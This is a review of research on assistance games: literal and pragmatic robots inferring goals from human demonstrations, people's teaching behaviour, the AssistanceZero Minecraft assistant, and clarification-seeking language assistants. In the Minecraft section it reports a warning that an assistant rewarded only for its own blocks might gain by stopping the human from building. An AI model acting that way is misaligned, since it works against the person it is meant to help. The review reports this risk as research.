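One goal lay above and to the right of the start. Going up and then right took as many steps as going right and then up, but the second route began like the route to another goal in the lower right corner, so going up first was the clearer signal. Across this goal and a similar one, the showing group took the clearer route 61% of the time and the doing group 35%.

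The pragmatic robot in the block game relies on people to break ties this way, by putting a block on top when they want the tall shape. Ho and colleagues' result suggests that people tend to do this, but perhaps not often enough. Suppose people who wanted the tall shape chose the top only 61% of the time, and the wide shape had a prior probability of 0.2. A side placement would then have a weight of 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31 for the tall shape and 0.2 for the wide one. The pragmatic robot would copy the placement and be wrong more often than right. This comparison is rough because the two tasks are different.

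People also taught in a way the model didn't predict. The model predicted no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner, but the showing group swerved more on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow goal tile earned 10 points, and white tiles were always worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Another sixty people took part, and Ho and colleagues dropped two because of missing data. Everyone first practised with all eight reward functions.

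The experimenters then told each person which colours were safe. People in the doing group earned two cents for each point they scored with their own moves. People in the showing group earned the same, but the experimenters also told them that another person would watch their moves, apply the lesson to a different grid, and add points to the demonstrator's bonus.

The doing group took efficient routes to the goal. The showing group wandered over the safe colours and often went back and forth between them:

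| Average measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

A simple example shows why this would teach a literal robot. Suppose a person can cross either a white tile or an orange one, and the two routes are otherwise equal. With β = 1, she steps on the orange tile half the time if orange is safe and 12% of the time if it is dangerous. If the robot's belief that orange is safe starts at ½, it rises to 0.81 after one such step and to 0.95 after two. Avoiding orange once is weaker evidence and lowers the belief only from ½ to 0.36.

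When Ho and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm on the demonstrations, it recovered the true rewards better from the showing group's demonstrations. This supports one part of Milli and Dragan's ranking, that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human.

However, the two groups earned about the same number of points, so participants gave up almost no points by teaching in this game. The learner was also an imaginary person rather than a robot. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action*, a fuller account of the experiment, that they paid each participant what she would have received if her partner had done as well as possible. The demonstrations therefore show how people teach a stranger who never responds. Some participants may also have expected this stranger to realise that they were teaching, which a literal robot doesn't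 do.

### Both robots on the same demonstrations

Milli and Dragan gave the coloured-tile demonstrations to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot. Each robot initially assigned equal probability to all eight reward functions, updated those probabilities after every step, and then guessed the most likely function. Accuracy was the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

The literal robot expected a Boltzmann-rational person who cared only about points. The pragmatic robot expected one who also received a bonus for teaching at each step:

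r′ = r + κ × (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

Here r is the ordinary reward and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. If a step lowers the literal robot's belief in the truth, the bonus is negative. Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole demonstration add up to κ times the difference between the final belief and the starting belief of 1/8. The model therefore predicts that she will loop over safe tiles until the literal robot is nearly convinced, and then head for the goal.

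Milli and Dragan took the settings for both models from earlier work by Ho's group, which had chosen them to match the human demonstrations. The pragmatic robot therefore had a well-regarded model of teaching that researchers had already tuned to people's behaviour in this task. From most to least accurate, the pairs ranked as follows:

1. showing group with the literal robot
2. showing group with the pragmatic robot
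3. doing group with the literal robot
4. doing group with the pragmatic robot

The theorem predicts that the second pair will do best and that the last pair will do worse than the first. The last pair did do worse than the first, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference between the first two pairs wasn't significant, so the results don't establish that the literal robot is better with people who are trying to teach. But the pragmatic robot showed no sign of the advantage it is built to have.

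This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the people in the showing group evidently didn't behave like H1. When Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected.

The result gives designers a stronger reason than the theorem did to avoid the pragmatic robot. In these data, the robot had no advantage with teachers, so it would not have been the better choice whatever the share of teachers.

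### People who teach only part of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group were behaving literally, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of the showing group.

A pragmatic robot is likely to infer too much from the rest, as it did on the grass. If orange and purple are both safe and someone walks over orange only because it is on her way, the robot takes her route as evidence that purple is dangerous.

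To see how much this matters, Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group that followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot must therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time on the literal demonstrations.

Another model mixes the two within a single demonstration. At each step, the simulated person follows the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model with probability 1 − α. An α of 0.5 best fitted the showing group as a whole. But even 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than 0 and 1, which suggests that both pure models assign probabilities near zero to some of the things people did. For example, if the pedagogic model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it ½, a 1% share of the literal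 model raises the probability to about one in 200.

When every simulated person had an α of 0.5, the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 90% only when Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person the α that best fitted a real participant. These values were spread out and tended to form two clusters. The robot is apparently more accurate when everyone teaches to some extent than when some people teach and others don't.

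Ho and colleagues' later analysis also suggests that people differ widely. They compared a purely task-directed model with one that had three extra parameters for teaching. In the doing group, the extra parameters improved the fit by an average of 3.5 on the usual test statistic, close to the 3 expected by chance. In the showing group, the average improvement was 13.5, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

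This still doesn't explain the whole result. In Milli and Dragan's simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy stayed ahead of the literal robot, but with the real showing group it fell slightly behind. People must have departed from the model in some other way that hurt the pragmatic robot more, which Milli and Dragan don't identify. They consider such unknown departures a stronger reason to choose the literal robot than the results from the simulated mixtures.

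One possible explanation is the length of the demonstrations. The teaching bonus disappears once the literal robot is confident about the reward function, but Ho and colleagues mention that some participants took more than 25 steps. Small modelling errors at each step can also compound. If the model favours the wrong reward function by a factor of 1.2 at each step, the odds are off by a factor of about 95 after 25 steps. Nobody has tested this explanation.

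### When better predictions lead to worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't improve its inferences when Milli and Dragan tried it. They had the robot expect the mixture of the two models, which predicted the showing group's moves much better.

They explain this by distinguishing two ways to score a model of a person. *Predictive likelihood* is the probability the model assigns to people's actions, given their goals. *Inferential likelihood* is the probability a robot assigns to people's true goals after applying Bayes' rule with that model. A robot needs a model with high inferential likelihood, but researchers usually fit models to maximize predictive likelihood.

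Milli and Dragan show with nine observations that the two can disagree. There are two goals and three actions, and the robot considers the goals equally likely beforehand. The two models differ only in what they expect under goal 2:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal 1, times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| goal 2, times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
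| goal 2, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| goal 2, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts the data better. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times the second model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, mainly because it predicts that action 3 will be common under goal 2.

That advantage is worthless for inferring the goal. Action 3 never occurs under goal 1, so a robot with either model is certain of goal 2 when it sees that action. Likewise, action 1 always reveals goal 1. Only the three observations of action 2 are ambiguous. With the first model, the robot gives each goal a probability of ½ after action 2, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. With the second model, it gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Goal 1 was the true goal once and goal 2 twice, so the inferential likelihood is

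(1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

This is higher than 1/8, so the model with worse predictions makes better inferences. The paper prints the exponent as 3, which would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the result. The exponent should be 2 because action 2 occurs only twice under goal 2, so the paper's claim is correct.

The example depends on the robot having the wrong prior. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but the robot treats the goals as equally likely. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly, and the second does better at inference only because its error offsets the error in the prior. If the robot started with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the first model would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

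Each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions, so the robots' equal prior was correct and can't explain their results. Even with a correct prior, one model can predict demonstrations better than another but infer the reward function less accurately. Suppose people tend to begin with a loop to the left whichever colours are safe. A model that gives this loop a high probability will predict the demonstrations better, although the loop carries no information about the colours. If the same model is slightly wrong about which tiles people visit to show that those tiles are safe, it can have the higher predictive likelihood and still mislead the robot.

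A designer could instead fit the model directly to infer the goal well. Milli and Dragan point out that this is harder to compute, because the score for each demonstration then depends on the model's predictions under every possible goal.

### Teaching at a price

In the tile game, people could teach without losing points. In an experiment from Ho and colleagues' later paper, teaching was risky. Eighty people crossed a grid with red tiles that took away 10 points and green "jumper" tiles that could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones once in four. People in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner who watched them could tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak.

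Jumping toward a red tile from a strong jumper loses 2.5 points on average, but it is a good signal that the jumper is strong, because someone with weak jumpers would be foolish to try it. The signal works only if the observer thinks about why the teacher took the risk. The showing group made more jumps than the doing group, and more of those jumps were risky. A model of a teacher who expects the observer to reason about her intentions predicted this, but a model of a teacher who expects the observer to learn only from how often the jumps succeed did not.

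This is good evidence that people can plan at the level of H1, who thinks about what a literal learner will infer from her choices, but weaker evidence of how much they would give up to teach. The teacher got 100 points more for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so a jump that lost her 2.5 points on average only had to raise the chance of a correct answer by 2.5 percentage points to make up for the loss. The teaching model fitted even the doing group's moves better than a purely task-directed model did, so a better fit doesn't prove that someone is teaching.

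Ho and colleagues also tested human observers, who can be compared with the two robots. New participants watched the coloured-tile demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Only some were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone from the showing group raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised them by a factor of only 1.14.

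The pragmatic information didn't help observers significantly more with real teachers than with people who were just doing the task. If observers had been reasoning like R1, it should have helped with the teachers and hurt with the others. Perhaps the information made observers pay more attention. In the jumper game, demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but the pragmatic information had no effect. For human observers too, the demonstrator's teaching mattered much more than the observer's awareness of it.

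The simulated observers in the same paper did slightly better when they interpreted the coloured-tile demonstrations pragmatically, but Milli and Dragan's robot did not. Ho and colleagues measured the probability an observer gave to the truth about each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if it was right about all three colours. A benefit this small could easily depend on the scoring or on the details of the model.

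Outside the laboratory, people often make it obvious that they are teaching. In a study by Butler and Markman that Ho and colleagues reanalysed, an adult put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block without addressing them. A person could give a robot the same kind of cue, so that it would have less need to guess whether she was teaching.

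### People cooking with a pragmatic robot

Malik and colleagues instead told people what kind of robot they were working with. In their pilot, 12 people prepared dishes with two virtual robots in the simulated kitchen. One robot followed the optimal policy, and the other was an IRL robot. The experimenters introduced the first as a "student" that expected to be taught and the second as an "observer" that would learn by watching the participants do their best.

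Each task had three ingredients and two turns, and nobody could finish a dish without the robot's help. Each person worked once with each robot on problems with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The pragmatic robot did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was clearly more successful with five.

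Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with. The labels may have influenced these opinions, since a "student" sounds more responsive than an "observer".

Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said that with either robot she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If these reports are accurate, the IRL robot was usually working with a teacher, and the comparison measures how much a teacher gains from a pragmatic robot. With five recipes, teachers did gain something, unlike in Milli and Dragan's analysis. In the kitchen task, they had only two turns and a few possible actions, and they could see the robot's move before choosing their own, so it was probably easier to teach in the way the robot expected.

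Malik and colleagues call this strong evidence for assistance games in practice, which seems too strong for a pilot they also describe as very preliminary. The five-recipe result rests on 12 attempts with each robot. The participants were aged 18 to 25, ten were men, and ten had a technical background. The pilot also can't show what would happen if people didn't know that one robot expected to be taught. Malik and colleagues note that teaching may be harder in longer tasks.

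### How far people think about the learner

There is some evidence that people keep track of what human learners believe, just as the human in an assistance game has to keep track of what the robot believes. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach learners how to answer multiple-choice questions. Brain regions that people use to think about other minds represented what the learner believed.

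But this kind of reasoning takes effort, and people don't always do it. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes plan what to teach and sometimes rely on simple rules of thumb, adapting their thinking to avoid mental effort. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* treats these as two separate strategies. Rules of thumb could help explain the differences within Ho and colleagues' showing group, because someone who teaches by one would match neither the literal nor the pedagogic model. For example, she might touch every safe colour twice, whatever the learner already knows.

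None of this shows that people also reason about a robot that knows they are teaching. Ho and colleagues model a demonstrator who reasons only about a literal observer, and they leave deeper reasoning for later work.

People can also be wrong about what a learner knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. The 24 possible rules were based on colour, shape, number or fill. A teacher who thinks only about colour may keep sorting red and blue cards and forget to rule out the other features.

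One version of the learner modeled what the teacher thought it knew. If it detected a mistake in the teacher's belief, it might reply that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that fill was still possible. Teachers chose more informative cards with this learner than with one that reported only its own uncertainty.

The learner in this study did respond, so the study shows that people adjust their teaching to what they learn about the learner. It also suggests that Fisac and colleagues were optimistic to treat errors in estimating the robot's belief as random noise, because some errors are systematic. But the study compared kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show whether the learner should have interpreted the cards literally or pragmatically.

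A teacher may also be wrong about what the learner can see. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that differences between what the teacher and learner could see disrupted teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration. The problem may therefore be less serious for robots that learn from demonstrations.

### Teaching a robot that may not be learning

People adapt to a robot even if it isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot followed a script, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. When a robot learned only after the session, people couldn't see what it still needed and tended to give it less varied demonstrations.

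A robot's designer therefore partly determines what share of people teach. A robot that looks attentive may turn literal humans into teachers, and one that gives no sign of learning may do the opposite. The review drew its 20 studies from a single reference list and wasn't meant to be comprehensive, so it can't be used to estimate how large these effects are.

People also differ in what they think teaching is. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people six videos of simulated robots learning by trial and error, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After each video, the participants wrote how they would help the robot learn. Some would have praised or corrected it, and others would have demonstrated the task or given it a map of the room.

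Some people said they would deliberately do nothing, to let the robot become independent or to see whether it had finished learning. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, by contrast, the robot took waiting to mean that the human wanted a sandwich. A robot that interpreted waiting this way would misread a person who was just giving it a chance to practise. Hilpert and colleagues kept people from interacting with the robots because they wanted to know how people would teach before adapting to a robot's flaws. The answers are therefore only what people said they would do, and many might act differently once a robot had brought them the wrong dish.

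## Training a robot against a fixed human model

People teach in too many different ways for a simple formula to predict them well. A designer can instead train a model of the human on recordings of real people, then hold it fixed and train only the robot against it. This approach has handled far larger games than any method that plans for both players.

Fixing the human's policy removes the circularity, just as assuming a literal human did. The robot still has to act without knowing the goal, so the remaining problem is a POMDP.

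The fixed human model can also include teaching. Suppose a designer records people in the grass example who take the pavement half the time when the grass is open. A robot trained on these recordings, like the literal robot, will assign a probability of 1/3 to the grass being open after it sees someone take the pavement. If the people recorded are teaching, and take the pavement only a quarter of the time when the grass is open, the probability is 1/5, as it was for the pragmatic robot. An equal mixture of the two groups gives 3/11. The robot learns to expect as much teaching as there is in the recordings, but training can't lead to a better code because the simulated human never changes how she signals.

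### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built the largest example, the Minecraft game mentioned earlier. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the finished design. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The designs are houses that people built in an earlier study, and the tests use houses left out of training.

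They first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant barely helped. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average, so an assistant should build only when p is above ½. For an untrained assistant, p is nearly always below ½, so it first learns not to build and then gets little practice at building. The human's moves also change the shared reward, which makes the effect of the assistant's own moves hard to isolate.

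AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. These are the results with a simulated human who had learned to imitate real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO after extensive tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
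| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The tuned version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which, like POMCP, concentrates on promising sequences of moves. The search has to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so the network makes four predictions from the history of play:

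- which actions the assistant should consider
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs at each location in the finished house
- what the human will do next

In each simulated turn, the search picks an action for the assistant and samples one for the human from the network's prediction. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted designs. The network then predicts the design again from the longer history, which includes the human's simulated move, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from her.

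The goal prediction replaces the explicit belief used in the earlier sections. No computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but the goal prediction needs only 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities at each of 1,100 locations. It loses some information, but it is enough to compute the expected reward for placing a block. Each block earns or loses its point separately, so that reward depends only on the probabilities at the block's location.

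Training alternates between playing games with the search and adjusting the network to match the results. After training, the network did just as well without the search. But the assistant needed memory, because most of the evidence about the design is in what the human has already done. In a smaller test, an assistant that couldn't remember earlier moves built a net −0.6% of the house, compared with 25.2% for the full version.

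### Eight models of one player

The human model limits how good the assistant can be, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. One of these, trained with PPO, approximates the Boltzmann-rational human. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people, who played 18 games in total, half alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to find moves that earn reward, favouring those that are more likely under the imitation model.

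Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
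| imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave about a 15% probability to what the person did. At 12.23, that probability is about 1 in 200,000. The efficient builders also worked much faster than people. Pure imitation fell behind people because its small errors added up. piKL predicted people almost as well as pure imitation did and worked at their pace.

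Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two efficient builders produced the worst. This is a reason for caution about the usual method of building a literal robot, which is to derive the human's behaviour from reward alone.

The table also weakly suggests that people act differently when they have an assistant. In the assisted games, the model trained on such games assigned people's actions about 9% more probability than the model trained on solo games. Players may have been teaching the assistant, or avoiding work that it was about to do. With nine games of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

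### Sixteen people and a blueprint

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each a different house to build, shown as a see-through blueprint. Each person built their house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an expert human assistant, and once with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. That last assistant had learned first to predict builders' moves without seeing the design, then to imitate the human expert. Because people get faster with repetition, the researchers balanced the order of the four conditions. They told participants nothing about the assistants.

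Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. In simulation, the piKL human placed and broke 245 blocks alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

This is good evidence that a large assistance game can produce a useful assistant. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because the expert's demonstrations came from only nine games. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human feedback. They considered that method hard to apply here because most moves are steps in some direction, and it is unclear how anyone would rate a step to the left.

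Participants were especially impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the other wrong ones. Laidlaw and colleagues list this and understanding "pragmatic communication" among the behaviours that emerged without being programmed.

But a literal robot could learn from a correction in the same way. Suppose the assistant has built a wall four blocks high and thinks there is an 80% chance that the person wants four and a 20% chance that she wants three. A person who wants three might break a block in the top row on 10% of her moves, and a person who wants four might do so by accident on 0.1%. After one broken block, the weights are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for three and 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for four, so the assistant is 96% sure that the wall should be three high. A person who wants three would have to remove the block even if nobody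 was watching. The study didn't test whether participants broke blocks, or chose which parts to build first, to inform the assistant.

### A human who doesn't consider what the robot knows

In the formal description of AssistanceZero, the human's policy depends only on the state of the world and her goal. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as having proved that some optimal human policy has this form. But that proof is about policies that may also depend on the robot's belief, and leaving the belief out can lower the reward.

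In the earlier wet grass example, the woman loses 1.5 each time she crosses, and the robot gains 1 each time it correctly takes the shortcut. On the first of four trips, there is a 50% chance that a parked lorry blocks the grass for both of them. The lorry drives away after that trip.

Suppose the grass is open. If there was no lorry, she should cross on the first trip, for a total of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and stay on the pavement afterwards because the robot already knows the grass is open. If there was a lorry, she should cross on the second trip, for a total of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The average is 2. On the second trip, the scene looks the same in both cases, so she can tell whether to cross only from the robot's belief. If she ignores it, her best policy is to always wait until the second trip to cross, which earns 1.5.

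The loss is probably smaller in Minecraft, where a misplaced block shows her what the assistant has misunderstood. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues also relaxed the assumption, because a model that remembered earlier moves predicted people better. Without memory, cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 in solo games and from 1.99 to 2.12 in assisted ones. Memory helped more without an assistant, so most of its benefit can't have come from keeping track of what the assistant knew. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest memory helps the model recognise how skilled a player is.

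A fixed model also leaves out the human's incentive to teach, even if the data used to build it include some teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had captured that incentive by making the human a player.

It also can't adapt to people who change their behavior. Someone who notices that the assistant finishes her corrections might break one block and then wait. In the example above, a person who wants a lower wall is modeled as breaking another block on 10% of her moves, so the assistant would treat each move she spends waiting as slight evidence that she is now satisfied. After about 31 such moves, it would be back to even odds on whether she wants a lower wall. It would probably have removed the other blocks long before then, but the same error could matter in a slower task or with weaker evidence.

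A designer could record people using the new assistant, refit the human model to those recordings and retrain the assistant. This would be iterated best response with real people as one player, and it could settle on a poor code, as it can in the smaller games. Laidlaw and colleagues completed one round of this cycle, using recordings in which a person played the assistant.

### Artificial teachers and learners

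A few years earlier, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained both a learner and an artificial teacher that took the human's place. Two simulated robot arms each had three coloured blocks, which they could arrange to meet 35 different goals. The teacher demonstrated a goal, and the learner had to infer the goal and achieve it.

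Demonstrations in this game can easily be ambiguous. If the green and red blocks are side by side and the teacher pushes the blue block to them, the goal could be to put blue next to green or next to red. If the goal is blue next to green, a better teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

To train such a teacher, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had it reach a goal and then use Bayes' rule to infer that goal from its own movements, as if it were watching someone else. It earned an extra reward if it inferred the goal correctly. This reduced the share of ambiguous demonstrations from 64% to 9% in situations chosen because they were likely to cause confusion. The "pragmatic" learner earned the same kind of bonus for inferring its own goals from its movements. All the learners were told whether they had guessed the teacher's goal correctly.

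The table multiplies the share of goals that the learner inferred correctly by the share that it could achieve:

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

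The combination quadrupled the score when demonstrations were scarce and added much less when they were plentiful.

The second row doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which a literal human with a pragmatic robot comes last. That ranking depends on the literal robot already being the best response to the literal human, whereas these learners were still being trained. "Pragmatic" also means something different here. The learner interprets every demonstration with its own policy, as if it were the one acting, and never considers why the teacher chose that demonstration. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither side has a model of the other, and leave adding one to future work. They found that agents communicate better after learning to make their own behaviour distinctive, which is useful but isn't the equilibrium between a teacher and an interpreter.

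### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying their approach to chatbots, with messages as the actions and a language model simulating the user. Several groups have since built parts of this.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) comes closest to the original theory. It defines a conversation as an assistance game, fixes a model of the user, and plans one step ahead. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement justifies asking.

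Suppose the more likely of two meanings has a probability of 0.6, a correct response scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the assistant has only one chance, answering immediately scores 0.6 on average and asking first scores 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering immediately scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 on average, which is better than asking first because the 0.1 is subtracted only when the guess is wrong.

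In a simulated household where users had unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification overall when users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned more, apparently because they spent the extra reasoning on writing an answer.

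The users were language models too. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulator used to test it, which makes the test more realistic. Human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call an evaluation with real users an important next step.

Other systems relax different assumptions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user's goal change, as when someone asks for cake ingredients and later adds "no dairy". Its agent keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, and adds, removes and ranks them as the conversation goes on. It matched users' intentions better than agents without such a list in shopping, household and coding tasks, again with simulated users. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*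 (2025) trains models to choose between guessing, asking and hedging, based on numerical costs they are given. It does not infer a user's preferences over time, which it leaves to later work.

Language models may need less training to infer what people leave unsaid, since they learned from text written by people, who often mean more than they say. In the block-building test described earlier, Bila and colleagues found that all three models filled in missing details from context without any examples. They did so 89% to 98% of the time with the speaker for whom the natural inference was reliable. However, they inaccurately described the other speaker as leaving out more information. Both speakers left out the same amount and differed only in how reliable the natural inference was.

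### Which simulated users help with real ones

Two larger studies tested assistants on people. In the first, *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a language model that played a user with a hidden goal. They scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and judging the resulting conversation, so a question could earn credit for leading to a better answer. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

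Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with two different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a user, and the other was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. 283 people then compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the prompted model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58%.

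In tests with simulated users, an assistant trained with a role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but 72.9 with a fine-tuned user. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. Role-players tend to be cooperative and well organised, so an assistant trained with one gets little practice with people who are vague or withhold information. Training with a larger role-player didn't improve the assistant significantly, but training with a larger fine-tuned user did.

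This agrees with the Minecraft results, where human models based on data also produced the better assistants. It is harder to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' gains from a role-player. However, Wu and colleagues used a different language model and scored each reply separately, whereas Suh and colleagues gave each simulated conversation a single score. Suh and colleagues also tried only their simplest role-player on real people, though more elaborate ones did better on a benchmark.

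Suh and colleagues also point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. They fine-tuned theirs on users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. People who expect an assistant to infer what they mean may explain less than those users did. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) moves towards a more responsive simulator by having it assess each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. This could let the simulator react to signs of misunderstanding, although the paper evaluates the trained assistants on a benchmark.

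None of these studies tests whether users teach. They measure satisfaction, time, preferences between assistants or success at a task, any of which could improve even if no user chose her words to help the assistant learn. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) tests whether users change their prompts as an image generator improves, but it also leaves out teaching. Its 2,059 participants tried to reproduce a target image. The experimenters told them that the generator would remember nothing from one prompt to the next, so they had no reason to teach it anything.
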